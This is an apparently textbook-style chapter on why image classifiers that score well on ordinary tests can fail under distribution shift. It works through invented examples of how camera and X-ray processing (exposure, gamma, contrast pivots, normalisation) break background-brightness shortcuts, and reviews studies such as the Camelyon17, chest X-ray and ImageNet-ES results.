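A training task is underspecified when many models fit the data and score equally well on the usual test. In the two-feature example that illustrated gradient descent, models with background and object weights of (0.3, 0.1) and (0, 1) both score 100% when the background and object agree in every test image, but only the second is right when they conflict. The test cannot distinguish these models, so the training procedure, including its random starting point, determines which one we get.

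Real networks also differ in this way. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to detect breast cancer metastases in tissue images from the Camelyon17 dataset, then tested them on images from a hospital not in the training set. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan the tissue. Among classifiers with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The range remained wide when the researchers averaged each type of model over ten training runs. Strong random alterations of the training images reduced but did not remove the variation.

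This spread shows that the ordinary test cannot identify which classifiers will transfer to the new hospital, though the spread doesn't show which cue each one used. Miller and colleagues suggest that the similarity of images from the same slide or hospital may also contribute, because it makes the effective number of independent test images smaller than it appears.

### Evidence that test accuracy does predict

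Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, on ordinary test sets and on sets collected or altered differently. In most cases, models with higher accuracy on the ordinary test set also had higher accuracy on the other set, and the relation was close enough to linear to predict one accuracy from the other. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. The Camelyon17 dataset was an exception.

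The line appears after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. R², the share of variation that the line explains, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife camera photographs from new places, it was 0.881 among models already trained on ImageNet and 0.536 among models trained from scratch. Changing the amount of training data or the length of training moved models along the line but rarely away from it.

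The relation also held when the researchers artificially brightened CIFAR-10 images, with an R² of 0.940 across 519 models. This offers limited reassurance about background shortcuts, because the alteration brightens images of every class and does not deliberately pair brighter backgrounds with a different class. Accuracy can also fall sharply even when R² is high, since a high R² only means that the fall is predictable.

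This evidence gives a developer who knows nothing else about the models a good reason to prefer the more accurate one, which is S in the example.

### When the relation holds and when it breaks

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model of the data. Each image is a list of d numbers whose average is μ for one class and −μ for the other, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has a probit accuracy of θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖), where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. A shift then multiplies μ by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and adds a displacement of length β to μ in a random direction Δ. The new probit accuracy is

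(α/γ) × old probit accuracy + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖).

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the second term is close to zero and the first term alone gives a straight line. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5% and one with 99% falls to 94.8%, so the more accurate classifier remains more accurate.

The argument depends on the shift being unrelated to what the classifiers use. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can be far from linear if someone chooses the shift knowing the models. A change in the background can have the same effect unintentionally, since the networks that rely on the background all use the cue that changes.

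The next table shows this for an invented case with two features and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The background feature averages 2 for helicopters and −2 for airliners, and the object feature averages 1 and −1. The columns on the right show accuracy after the background average halves, drops to zero or changes sign.

| Background weight, object weight | Ordinary test | Background cue halved | Background cue uninformative | Background cue reversed |
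|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1, 1 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| 2, 1 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 67.3% | 9.0% |

When the cue is only half as strong, both classifiers that use the background still beat the one that ignores it, so ordinary test accuracy remains a fair guide. When the cue is uninformative, the ranking by ordinary test accuracy is exactly reversed. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives a similar condition. The test sets that can reveal reliance on a non-causal correlation are those where the correlation reverses or becomes weak enough relative to noise, and accuracy on these sets does not have a strong positive relation to ordinary test accuracy.

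A line may therefore reflect the choice of test set. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) examined widely used benchmarks for robustness to spurious correlations and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They conclude that these benchmarks lack the shifts that would make reliance on such correlations harmful. They suggest building better test sets from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which change correlations without an experimenter's help. Their argument limits what the line can show about shortcuts, without invalidating the line Miller and colleagues measured.

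The choice of models also affects whether the dependence is visible. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, returned to Camelyon17 with ten networks that differed only in their random starting points. They retrained each network's last layer from ten random starts, for one to ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, more passes slightly raised accuracy on images from the original hospitals and lowered it at the new one. This pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes. Those classifiers formed a vertical band, with similar accuracy on images from the original hospitals but very different accuracy at the new one.

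Because ordinary training produced classifiers with only a narrow range of test accuracy, Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. Among these, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with ordinary test accuracy and then fell. They also found inverse relations in four of five further datasets. On Waterbirds, the training pass with the highest ordinary accuracy did not have the highest worst-group accuracy. A developer who keeps only the model with the highest ordinary accuracy would therefore miss models that do better at a new hospital or on the worst group.

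Label errors can also reverse the usual positive relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an experiment with handwritten digits whose colour tended to match their label. Some training labels were wrong, while the shifted test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Among networks trained until they fitted the wrong labels too, those with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy on the shifted test set. The relation was positive when the training labels were correct, or when training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong ones.

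Finally, averaging can hide failures on a shifted test set as well as on the original one. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell normal from abnormal, and tested them on a fifth. Over the whole fifth collection, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy after the shift was 0.86. They then searched for the subset with the most negative correlation and checked it on models not used in the search. On the resulting subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the collection, the correlation was −0.60. Accuracy on the remaining 23% must therefore have risen with ordinary accuracy strongly enough to outweigh the rest.

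Wildlife photographs from a new camera location gave a similar result, with a correlation of 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the set. This subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the remaining images, such as daylight shots of bobcats in the middle of the frame, tended to look like the training photographs.

Since the method searches for negative relations, finding one is less surprising than it would be in a subset chosen beforehand. Chance and image difficulty are still unlikely explanations, because random subsets kept the strong positive correlation and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation. The size of the effect varied greatly, and in a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, only a small subset showed even a weak negative relation. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in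 an early version of their abstract that the positive relation "is often" an artifact of averaging, but the published version has "can be", which fits the results better.

The search also does not identify the cue responsible. Salaudeen and colleagues used models that process images and text to describe what the selected pictures had in common, but the descriptions were inconsistent and unreliable. Their approach required hundreds or thousands of trained models for each dataset, far more than a developer checking one classifier would normally have.

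## What exposure, contrast and tone changes do to a background cue

A camera or scanner turns raw sensor readings into a stored picture through a series of steps called the image processing pipeline. Most of these steps affect how bright sky or tarmac looks in the file. Some changes leave a background shortcut as accurate as before, while others of similar or smaller size make it no more accurate than guessing.

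Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, describe a typical camera pipeline. The camera sets the exposure and gain, corrects known faults of the sensor and lens, and fills in missing colours, since each sensor pixel records only red, green or blue. It then applies white balance, adjusts colour and tone, reduces noise and compresses the result. Cui, Yang and Harada (2025) note in *RAW-Adapter* that the order varies between manufacturers.

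### An invented classifier with one threshold

In an invented example for comparing the steps, a classifier answers "A" when the mean brightness of the background is above 0.5 and "B" otherwise. Brightness is the stored pixel value divided by 255, so it runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Half the test pictures belong to each class. Each background is a uniform grey. Its brightness is normally distributed within each class, with an average of 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and a standard deviation of 0.05 for both. The threshold is two standard deviations from each average, so the classifier gets 97.7% of each class right.

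A processing step changes the background's brightness but not the classifier's threshold, which stays at 0.5. To find the new accuracy, we only need to find the original brightness that the step turns into 0.5. The classifier answers A for backgrounds that were originally lighter than this effective threshold and B for darker ones.

### Exposure and gain

A change of exposure, whether through the aperture, the shutter time or the sensor's amplification, multiplies all pixel values by one factor, the gain c:

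x' = cx

With a gain of 0.8, the backgrounds average 0.48 for A and 0.32 for B. On the original scale, the effective threshold is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, half a standard deviation above A's average. The classifier gets only 30.9% of A right but almost all of B, so its accuracy is 65.4%.

Photographers measure exposure in stops, each of which doubles or halves the light. *RawVLA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which altered the camera processing in simulated robot tasks, therefore writes the gain for a change of e stops as 2^e. *POS-ISP* (2026), a method for tuning camera processing to a task, allows changes of up to 3.5 stops either way, or gains from about 0.09 to 11. These gains act on the sensor values before the tone curve, which weakens their effect on the stored picture. With a standard curve, reducing exposure by less than three quarters of a stop is enough to multiply the stored values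 by 0.8.

Most phones set the exposure automatically, and Delbracio and colleagues list average brightness among the measurements phones use to do this. Suppose an object of brightness 0.3 fills a fifth of each invented picture and a background of brightness b fills the rest, so the picture's mean is 0.8b + 0.06. A camera that brings every picture to a mean of 0.46 turns a background of 0.6 into 0.51 and one of 0.4 into 0.48. A background of 0.5 doesn't change, so accuracy stays at 97.7%. If the camera aims for a mean of 0.5 instead, the two backgrounds become 0.56 and 0.53, both above 0.5, and accuracy falls to 51.1%. This small change in the target lowers accuracy so much because automatic exposure has moved the two classes' backgrounds close together.

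Other exposure rules remove the cue altogether. *NeRF in the Dark* (2021), a method for reconstructing scenes from raw photographs, divides all of a picture's values by their 97th percentile, the level that 97% of its pixels do not exceed. In the invented pictures, this level is nearly always the background's brightness, so dividing by it sets the background to 1 in both classes.

The lens correction is also a gain, but it varies across the frame. Less light reaches the edges of the sensor than the centre, so the camera multiplies pixel values at the edges by a larger factor. An error in this correction therefore affects a background around the edges more than an object in the middle.

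### Clipping

A file cannot store values above its maximum, so any value that a gain pushes beyond 1 is clipped to 1. Liu and colleagues point out that the reciprocal gain can restore a picture's brightness but cannot recover the clipped values.

In the invented example, a gain of 2.5 clips every background lighter than 0.4, including nearly all of A's and half of B's. Dividing by 2.5 afterwards turns all of these into 0.4, so the classifier answers B for every picture and its accuracy is 50%. Even the best rule for the restored values, which answers A at 0.4 and B for anything darker, gets only 75% right. A gain of 0.8 clips nothing, so lowering the threshold to 0.4 would bring accuracy back to 97.7%.

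Severe underexposure also loses information through rounding. If an image is multiplied by a gain of 1/64 and then stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, backgrounds of 0.6 and 0.4 both become 2, and no later brightening can separate them.

Clipping can remove object evidence too, as when an overexposed sky swallows a thin rotor blade.

### White balance

White balance compensates for the colour of the light. The camera estimates how strongly the light registers in red, green and blue, and divides each channel by the estimate for that channel. Each channel therefore has its own gain, so the effect on a background's brightness depends on the background's colour.

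Suppose that, in the invented example, A's backgrounds are blue skies with average red, green and blue values of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.75, and B's are neutral grey tarmac with a mean brightness of 0.4. A warmer setting that multiplies red by 1.2 and blue by 0.8 lowers the sky's mean brightness from 0.6 to 0.58 but leaves the tarmac's unchanged. Accuracy falls only slightly, to 96.4%. A classifier that relied on the sky's blueness would be affected more than one that relies on its brightness.

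Automatic white balance can also make the object's colour depend on the background. Cui and colleagues mention a traditional method that assumes the colours of a scene average to grey. When blue sky fills most of the frame, this method makes the sky greyer and tints the aircraft towards orange.

### The tone curve

The tone curve maps sensor values to stored brightness. A sensor distinguishes between 1,024 and 16,384 levels and the final picture usually has 256 or 1,024, so the camera has to compress the range. Delbracio and colleagues add that manufacturers also use the curve to make pictures more attractive, often by raising contrast. A common form is a power law with exponent g, known as gamma:

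x' = x^g

Raising pixel values to a power leaves black (0) and white (1) unchanged. An exponent above 1 darkens everything in between, and one below 1 lightens it. *BurstGP* (2026), a method for sharpening bursts of raw photographs, encodes its pictures with the conventional exponent of 1/2.2. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) uses the more general form kx^g, which combines a power law with a gain of k.

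Raising the stored pixel values to the power 1.5 turns a background of 0.6 into 0.46 and one of 0.4 into 0.25. On the original values, the effective threshold becomes 0.5^(1/1.5) = 0.63, which is 0.6 standard deviations above A's average. The classifier gets 27.5% of A and practically all of B right, for an accuracy of 63.7%. Accuracy fell because both typical backgrounds moved below the classifier's threshold of 0.5, not because the classes became harder to tell apart. The gap between the two backgrounds grew slightly, from 0.20 to 0.21.

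A tone curve can also be harmless to the same classifier. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (Cho, Ferradans and colleagues, 2026) uses a smooth-step curve, usually written as 3x² − 2x³. This S-shaped curve changes 0.6 to 0.65 and 0.4 to 0.35 but leaves 0.5 unchanged, so accuracy stays at 97.7%.

### Contrast and its pivot

A contrast change multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed grey level, the pivot p, by the contrast factor c:

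x' = p + c(x − p)

A contrast factor c below 1 moves all values towards the pivot p, and a factor above 1 moves them away from it. A threshold of 0.5 on the adjusted values is therefore equivalent to a threshold of p + (0.5 − p)/c on the original values.

With a factor of 0.4 and the pivot at 0.5, the backgrounds average 0.54 for A and 0.46 for B, and their standard deviation shrinks to 0.02. Both averages are still two standard deviations from the threshold, so accuracy remains 97.7%. With the pivot at 0.25, the averages are 0.39 and 0.31. The threshold is then equivalent to 0.25 + 0.25/0.4 = 0.875 on the original scale, far above every background, so the classifier always predicts B and its accuracy is 50%.

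The pivot can also be the picture's own mean, m, as it is in several widely used image libraries. The result then depends on the object as well. With the object of brightness 0.3 filling a fifth of the frame, m = 0.8b + 0.06, and the new background value is

m + 0.4(b − m) = 0.6m + 0.4b = 0.88b + 0.036.

This equals 0.5 when b is 0.527, which is 1.45 standard deviations below A's average and 2.55 above B's. The classifier gets 92.7% of A and 99.5% of B right, or 96.1% overall. The background changes little because it fills most of the picture, so it is already close to the mean.

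The table collects the results for the invented classifier.

| Change | 0.6 becomes | 0.4 becomes | Effective threshold | A correct | B correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Gain 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.625 | 30.9% | 100.0% | 65.4% |
| Gamma 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.630 | 27.5% | 100.0% | 63.7% |
| Contrast 0.4, pivot 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.500 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
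| Contrast 0.4, pivot 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.875 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Contrast 0.4, pivot at own mean | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.527 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 96.1% |

The pivot can matter more than the strength of the contrast change. A factor of 0.4 around a pivot of 0.5 does not lower accuracy, but the much milder factor of 0.8 lowers it to 88.6% around a pivot of 0.25 and to 65.4% around a pivot of 0. This last change is the same as the gain of 0.8, since a gain is a contrast change around black. A classifier that relies entirely on the background can therefore pass a severe contrast test if the pivot is near the classifier's threshold.

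Researchers place the pivot differently. Liu and colleagues put it at 0.18, the photographer's middle grey, but on sensor values rather than stored ones. A standard tone curve maps 0.18 to about 0.46. They also convert each brightness L to log(L / (1 − L)) before multiplying its distance from the converted pivot, then convert back, which keeps every result between 0 and 1 and so avoids clipping. *POS-ISP* blends the picture with a copy that has gone through an S-shaped curve, and the grey level that this curve leaves unchanged acts as the pivot. A description such as "reduced contrast by 60%" is therefore incomplete without the pivot and the stage of the pipeline.

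### Local contrast enhancement

The changes described so far apply the same formula to every pixel. Local contrast enhancement uses different curves in different parts of the picture, so two pixels with the same value can end up with different values. A common method in medical imaging is contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE), which divides the picture into tiles, spreads out the grey levels within each tile and limits how strongly it amplifies small differences.

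Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception*, trained a small network to divide a raw image into regions and apply a separate power law to each. They designed it to help object detectors, but the same operation can disrupt a classifier trained on other pictures. For example, an exponent of 1.5 darkens a sky from 0.6 to 0.46, while an exponent of 0.8 lightens an object from 0.3 to 0.38. The difference between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.08. Exponents further from 1 could make the object lighter than the sky, which no increasing tone curve applied to the whole picture could do. Local processing can therefore disrupt even a classifier that uses the background's brightness relative to the object rather than its absolute brightness.

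People outside a camera's manufacturer usually can't calculate in advance how its contrast and tone processing will affect a background cue. *Learning Digital Camera Pipeline for Extreme Low-Light Imaging* (2019) lists contrast enhancement and tone mapping among the proprietary steps that differ from camera to camera.

### Compression

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, breaks each block into frequencies and rounds the strength of each one, generally more coarsely for high frequencies. At quality 90, which Cho and colleagues use, rounding with the standard table shifts a block's average brightness by well under one grey level out of 255. Compression therefore hardly affects background brightness, though strong compression can blur or remove a thin rotor blade.

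Storing fewer grey levels can have similarly uneven effects. If the invented pictures kept only one bit per pixel, pixels above 0.5 would become white and the rest black. The background classifier would still score 97.7%, while a classifier that recognises aircraft by their details would probably do much worse. So robustness to lost detail is not evidence that a classifier uses the object.

### Linear and logarithmic X-ray detectors

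An X-ray machine's response function is the counterpart of a tone curve. It relates the radiation that reaches the detector to the pixel value the machine stores. A linear machine stores x = kE and a logarithmic one stores x = a + k log E, where E is the exposure and a and k are constants. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues, 2024) compared two logarithmic machines, from Fujifilm and Carestream, with a linear one from General Electric.

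In a hypothetical chest X-ray, the detector receives an exposure of 1 through the open air beside the patient, 0.1 through the lungs and 0.01 through the spine. A linear detector stores these values unchanged, while a logarithmic detector covering the same range stores 1, 0.5 and 0. The air, which is the background here, has the same value in both pictures, but the lungs are nearly black in the first and mid-grey in the second. (Displays usually invert these values so that bone looks white.) A classifier that uses the mean brightness of the whole picture would get very different inputs from the same patient.

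The two detector types also respond differently to a change in dose. Halving the dose halves every value from the linear detector, which is a gain of 0.5. It subtracts 0.15 from every value from the logarithmic detector, so the differences between regions stay the same except where values would fall below 0.

Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues say that the acquisition protocol and the device's image processing also alter pixel values. Their classifier, trained on Fujifilm images, did no better than chance on General Electric images. But the two manufacturers' machines differ in both image processing and response function, so we can't separate their effects from this result.

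### Ordinary causes of change

Much of the pipeline is software, so a firmware update can change the tone curve or local contrast enhancement without any change to the lens or sensor. New processing methods can also change which backgrounds clip. HDR+, which Google introduced on its Nexus and Pixel phones, merges two to eight frames that are underexposed to keep bright areas from saturating. A sky that an older phone stored as uniform white may therefore appear as a range of greys.

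A new device can have a different image-processing pipeline even when the hardware is similar. According to Delbracio and colleagues, two manufacturers may tune the same processing chip differently, and some sell the same camera with slightly more vivid colour settings in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. Cui and colleagues consider it common for training and test images to come from different cameras, and give the example of a model trained on pictures from a Nikon D3200 and tested on pictures from an iPhone X.

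Automatic exposure changes the picture even when the camera stays the same. As a helicopter flies and its background changes from bright sky to dark hillside, the camera may raise the exposure, which lightens both the hillside and the helicopter.

In medical imaging, a display window maps a chosen range of stored values onto the scale from black to white and clips values outside that range. If the window has width W and starts at L, a stored value x within it is displayed as (x − L)/W, which is a contrast change with factor 1/W. A window from 0.3 to 0.8 has a factor of 2 and a pivot of 0.6, and the invented classifier's accuracy is 92.0%. A window of the same width from 0.1 to 0.6 has a pivot of 0.2, and accuracy falls to 57.9%. Adjusting the window on a screen doesn't normally alter the original scan, but exporting the displayed picture to an ordinary image file makes the change permanent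 in that copy.

### What input normalisation cancels

Some ways of rescaling pixel values before they reach the network cancel some of these changes. Pixel values are commonly standardised with one mean M and one standard deviation S from the whole training set, but this cancels neither gain nor contrast changes, because M and S stay the same when the pictures change. In the invented example, M is 0.46 and S is about 0.13, so the classifier's threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.31 on the new scale. A gain of 0.8 moves A's average background from 1.09 to 0.16, below the threshold, and accuracy is 65.4%, the same as without standardising. Recomputing M and S from a new camera's pictures would cancel a constant gain if the camera sees the same mix of scenes, but not an automatic exposure that varies from picture to picture.

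The alternative is to standardise each picture by its own mean m and standard deviation s:

z = (x − m)/s

Gain and contrast changes both have the form x' = αx + β. For a gain, α = c and β = 0. For a contrast change with pivot p, α = c and β = (1 − c)p. The new mean is αm + β and, for positive α, the new standard deviation is αs. Therefore

z' = (αx + β − αm − β) / (αs) = (x − m)/s = z.

The standardised picture is the same as before, wherever the pivot was. Standardising also removes the effect of halving the dose on a linear or logarithmic X-ray detector. It does not remove the effect of a gamma change, which alters the relative distances between grey levels. The next table shows this for an invented picture in which dark (0.2), middle (0.4) and light (0.6) areas each fill a third of the frame.

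| Change before standardising | Dark area | Middle area | Light area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.22 | 0.00 | 1.22 |
| Gain 0.8 | −1.22 | 0.00 | 1.22 |
| Contrast 0.4, any pivot | −1.22 | 0.00 | 1.22 |
| Gamma 1.5 | −1.17 | −0.10 | 1.27 |
| Gain 2, with clipping | −1.34 | 0.27 | 1.07 |

The last row shows that even a gain no longer cancels once it has clipped part of the picture.

Standardising each picture can remove one background cue and create another. If a picture has only two greys, with a darker object filling a share f of the frame and a lighter background, standardising changes the background value to √(f / (1 − f)). When the object fills a fifth of the frame, the background becomes 0.5 whether it started at 0.6 or 0.4. This removes the original difference between A and B, but the background value now depends on the size of the object. If helicopters usually fill a tenth of the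 frame and airliners a fifth, their backgrounds become 0.33 and 0.5, and a network could use this difference to tell them apart.

Another method stretches each picture so that its darkest pixel becomes 0 and its lightest becomes 1. This also cancels gain and contrast changes, but a single extreme pixel can squeeze the other values into a narrow range. If a scene has values from 0.4 to 0.6, the stretch spreads them over the full range, but with a lamp of brightness 1 in view, the same scene reaches only from 0 to 0.33. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) reports this failure and avoids it with a trimmed histogram. In two tests on dashcam frames with contrast reduced to that of a particular camera, per-image rescaling raised accuracy from 47.7% to 78.2% and from 67.0% to 78.3%. It slightly lowered accuracy on pictures that already used the full range. These gains don't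 show whether the network was using the background or the object.

To cancel a gamma change, a method must ignore the distances between grey levels. Histogram equalisation does this by replacing each pixel's value with its rank, the share of pixels that are equally dark or darker. Any increasing tone curve leaves these ranks unchanged, apart from clipping and rounding, so equalisation also cancels the difference between linear and logarithmic response functions. It cannot undo local processing, which may change the order of the grey levels.

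*Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications* compared several such methods. The researchers trained models on X-rays from one system and tested them on X-rays from others. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random abnormal image higher than a random normal one (0.5 is chance). On 356 images from one of the other machine types, the AUC was 0.917 with whole-picture equalisation, 0.705 with CLAHE, and 0.544 with unsharp masking, which sharpens edges. Their own pipeline reached 0.944. The advantage of whole-picture equalisation over CLAHE fits the argument about ranks, but the methods also change how visible lung detail is, which could equally explain the difference.

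## Measured failures when the camera or scanner changes

Researchers have measured how much accuracy falls when X-ray machines, cameras or slide scanners change. The size of the fall doesn't reveal its cause.

### Three explanations for a loss of accuracy

In an invented example, a classifier gets 95% of aircraft photographs right with one camera and 70% with another. The classifier may be using a bright sky as a shortcut, which fails because the second camera records the sky as dark as the first recorded tarmac. The second camera may also destroy information by overexposing the sky until the rotor blades disappear, so that no classifier could find them. Or the pixel statistics may be unfamiliar. In that case the blades are still visible and the classifier uses them, but it learned them as strong dark lines and its filters barely respond to faint grey ones. A single failure can combine all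 three.

Training another network on pictures from the second camera tests whether those pictures have lost the information needed to tell the classes apart. If that network or any other does well on them, enough information remains, although some of it may be in the background. This doesn't show whether the original network failed because it relied on a background shortcut or because the image statistics were unfamiliar, since a new camera changes the object and the background together. Distinguishing these causes requires a crossed test, which varies background and contrast independently.

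### One network and three makes of X-ray machine

Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues trained VGG16, a convolutional network already trained on ordinary photographs, to tell chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from those of people without the disease. The 300 training images all came from one model of Fujifilm machine at a hospital in Santander, Spain. They tested the network on four sets of 94 images, each half COVID-19 and half controls. One set came from the same machine and hospital, and the other three from a second hospital nearby.

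They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The network gives each X-ray a score, and a user who wants a yes-or-no answer picks a threshold above which an image counts as COVID-19. Lowering the threshold detects more COVID-19 cases but also flags more controls. The ROC curve plots the share of cases detected against the share of controls flagged as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the share of all possible pairs of one COVID-19 image and one control in which the COVID-19 image scores higher. A set with 47 of each contains 2,209 pairs, so an AUC of 0.9 means that the network orders about 1,988 of them correctly.

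| Test images | Differences from the training images | Fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm, first hospital | None intended | Reference |
| Fujifilm, second hospital | Hospital and patients | 0.098 |
| Carestream, second hospital | Hospital, patients and image processing | 0.189 |
| General Electric, second hospital | Hospital, patients, image processing and response function | 0.335 |

The last drop lowered the network's AUC to 0.5, which is chance level, and implies an AUC of about 0.83 on the original machine. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues conclude that the response function was the main obstacle, followed by image processing and then differences between hospitals.

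The evidence for that ranking is weaker than the evidence that the network failed. AUC falls by 0.098, 0.091 and 0.146 over the three steps down the table, with reported 95% margins of roughly ±0.03 to ±0.06. A standard approximation for AUCs measured on separate sets of this size gives margins of 0.13 to 0.16, which are larger than the steps themselves. The total falls of 0.189 over two steps and 0.335 over all three still exceed their margins of about 0.14. The patients also differed between sets, with a median age of 61 in the first Fujifilm test set and 68 in the second. The 94 Carestream images came from only 44 patients, so they provide less independent evidence than images from 94 different patients would. The last step also combines the effects of image processing and response function.

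### What the X-ray results say about the cause

A misplaced brightness threshold cannot explain why the X-ray network's AUC fell to chance, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In the invented example of a classifier with one brightness threshold, a gain of 0.8 reduced accuracy from 97.7% to 65.4%, but the AUC would have stayed at 0.998 because class A's backgrounds were still lighter than class B's. Swapping a logarithmic response function for a linear one would also preserve that order.

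AUC can also hide a failure when the scanner changes. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a comparison of the same tissue slides on different scanners. AUC stayed largely stable, but calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) changed with the scanner. A clinic that acts on a fixed threshold could therefore treat the same tissue differently after changing scanners.

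Lost information probably doesn't explain the X-ray result. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues included an image as COVID-19 only if three radiologists had reported signs of the disease in it, so people could see the evidence in the General Electric images too. The researchers then shrank every image to 512 × 512 pixels, which may have removed some fine detail, but they did this for all the machines. A network trained and tested on General Electric images would have been a more direct check, but the study didn't include one.

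Attribution maps did not reveal the failure. For the network trained on 300 Fujifilm images, they highlighted the cloudy areas in the lungs of COVID-19 patients and nothing in the controls. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the network had learned causal relationships. But a map of this kind shows which areas influenced the network's output, not which property of those areas it used. A network that relied on the grey level of the lungs could produce the same map as one that relied on the shape of the cloudy areas, and grey levels depend on the machine.

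The researchers also grouped the test images by their features from the network's last convolutional layer. The images formed three clusters, one for each make of machine, and Fujifilm images from both hospitals mixed in the same cluster. Cropping the images to remove the metal markers at their edges did not change the result. This suggests that the General Electric images produced feature values unlike those from the training images, as we would expect if unfamiliar image statistics caused the failure. However, the clusters did not separate COVID-19 from control images even for the Fujifilm machine, where the network could tell them apart. The clustering therefore missed whatever features the network used for its diagnosis, so it can't show that a change in those features caused the failure.

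### Adding the third machine to the training images

Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues also trained a network on 202 Fujifilm images, half from each hospital, and 98 General Electric images. On Fujifilm images from the first hospital, its AUC was 0.080 lower than that of the network trained only on such images. Its attribution maps highlighted areas outside the lungs in both controls and COVID-19 patients, and the researchers concluded that it had learned spurious relationships.

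The machine was probably not the shortcut. COVID-19 patients made up half of the images from each machine, so recognising the machine would have barely helped the network predict the diagnosis. A simpler explanation for at least part of the loss is that only 101 training images came from the machine and hospital used in the test, compared with 300 for the original network. Another network, trained on 150 Fujifilm images from each hospital, had an AUC 0.029 lower than the original's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers would have had to add the General Electric images to the original 300, instead of replacing some of them, to separate the effect of mixing machines from that of having fewer relevant images.

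One proposal is to train a separate network for each model of machine. That would avoid unfamiliar image statistics, but each network could still learn a background shortcut from its own machine's images.

### The same pictures under different camera settings

The X-ray study compared different patients on different machines. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* by photographing the same pictures repeatedly. They displayed 2,000 pictures of 200 kinds of object on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one with the ceiling lamps on and off. They varied the shutter time, the aperture and the ISO setting, which controls the sensor's sensitivity, and also used the camera's automatic exposure. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs.

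Half of the pictures were for testing and were taken at 27 manual settings. The brightest setting combines ISO 16,000, a shutter speed of 1/4 second and an aperture of f/5. The darkest combines ISO 250, 1/1000 second and f/16. Their exposures differ by a factor of about 160,000, or 17 stops, so some settings produce nearly white or nearly black photographs.

The table gives the accuracy of six of the networks on the test photographs. The last column gives each network's accuracy at its best single manual setting.

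| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50, more pretraining and altered images | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

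ResNet-50 lost only 6 percentage points at its best manual setting. Photographing a screen therefore reduces accuracy only slightly by itself, and the camera settings account for most of the larger losses. ResNet-50 averaged 79.0% at its five best settings and 4.5% at its five worst with the lamps on, and 78.5% and 6.2% with the lamps off.

With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 scored a surprisingly low 34.4% with the lamps on and 30.0% with them off. Baek and colleagues argue that automatic exposure is designed to make photographs look good to people, and that the exposures it produces are not the best ones for networks. The set-up may also have lowered the scores, because the researchers cropped each photograph to the picture on the screen only after taking it. The camera may therefore have set the exposure for a frame that included the dark room, which would overexpose the screen.

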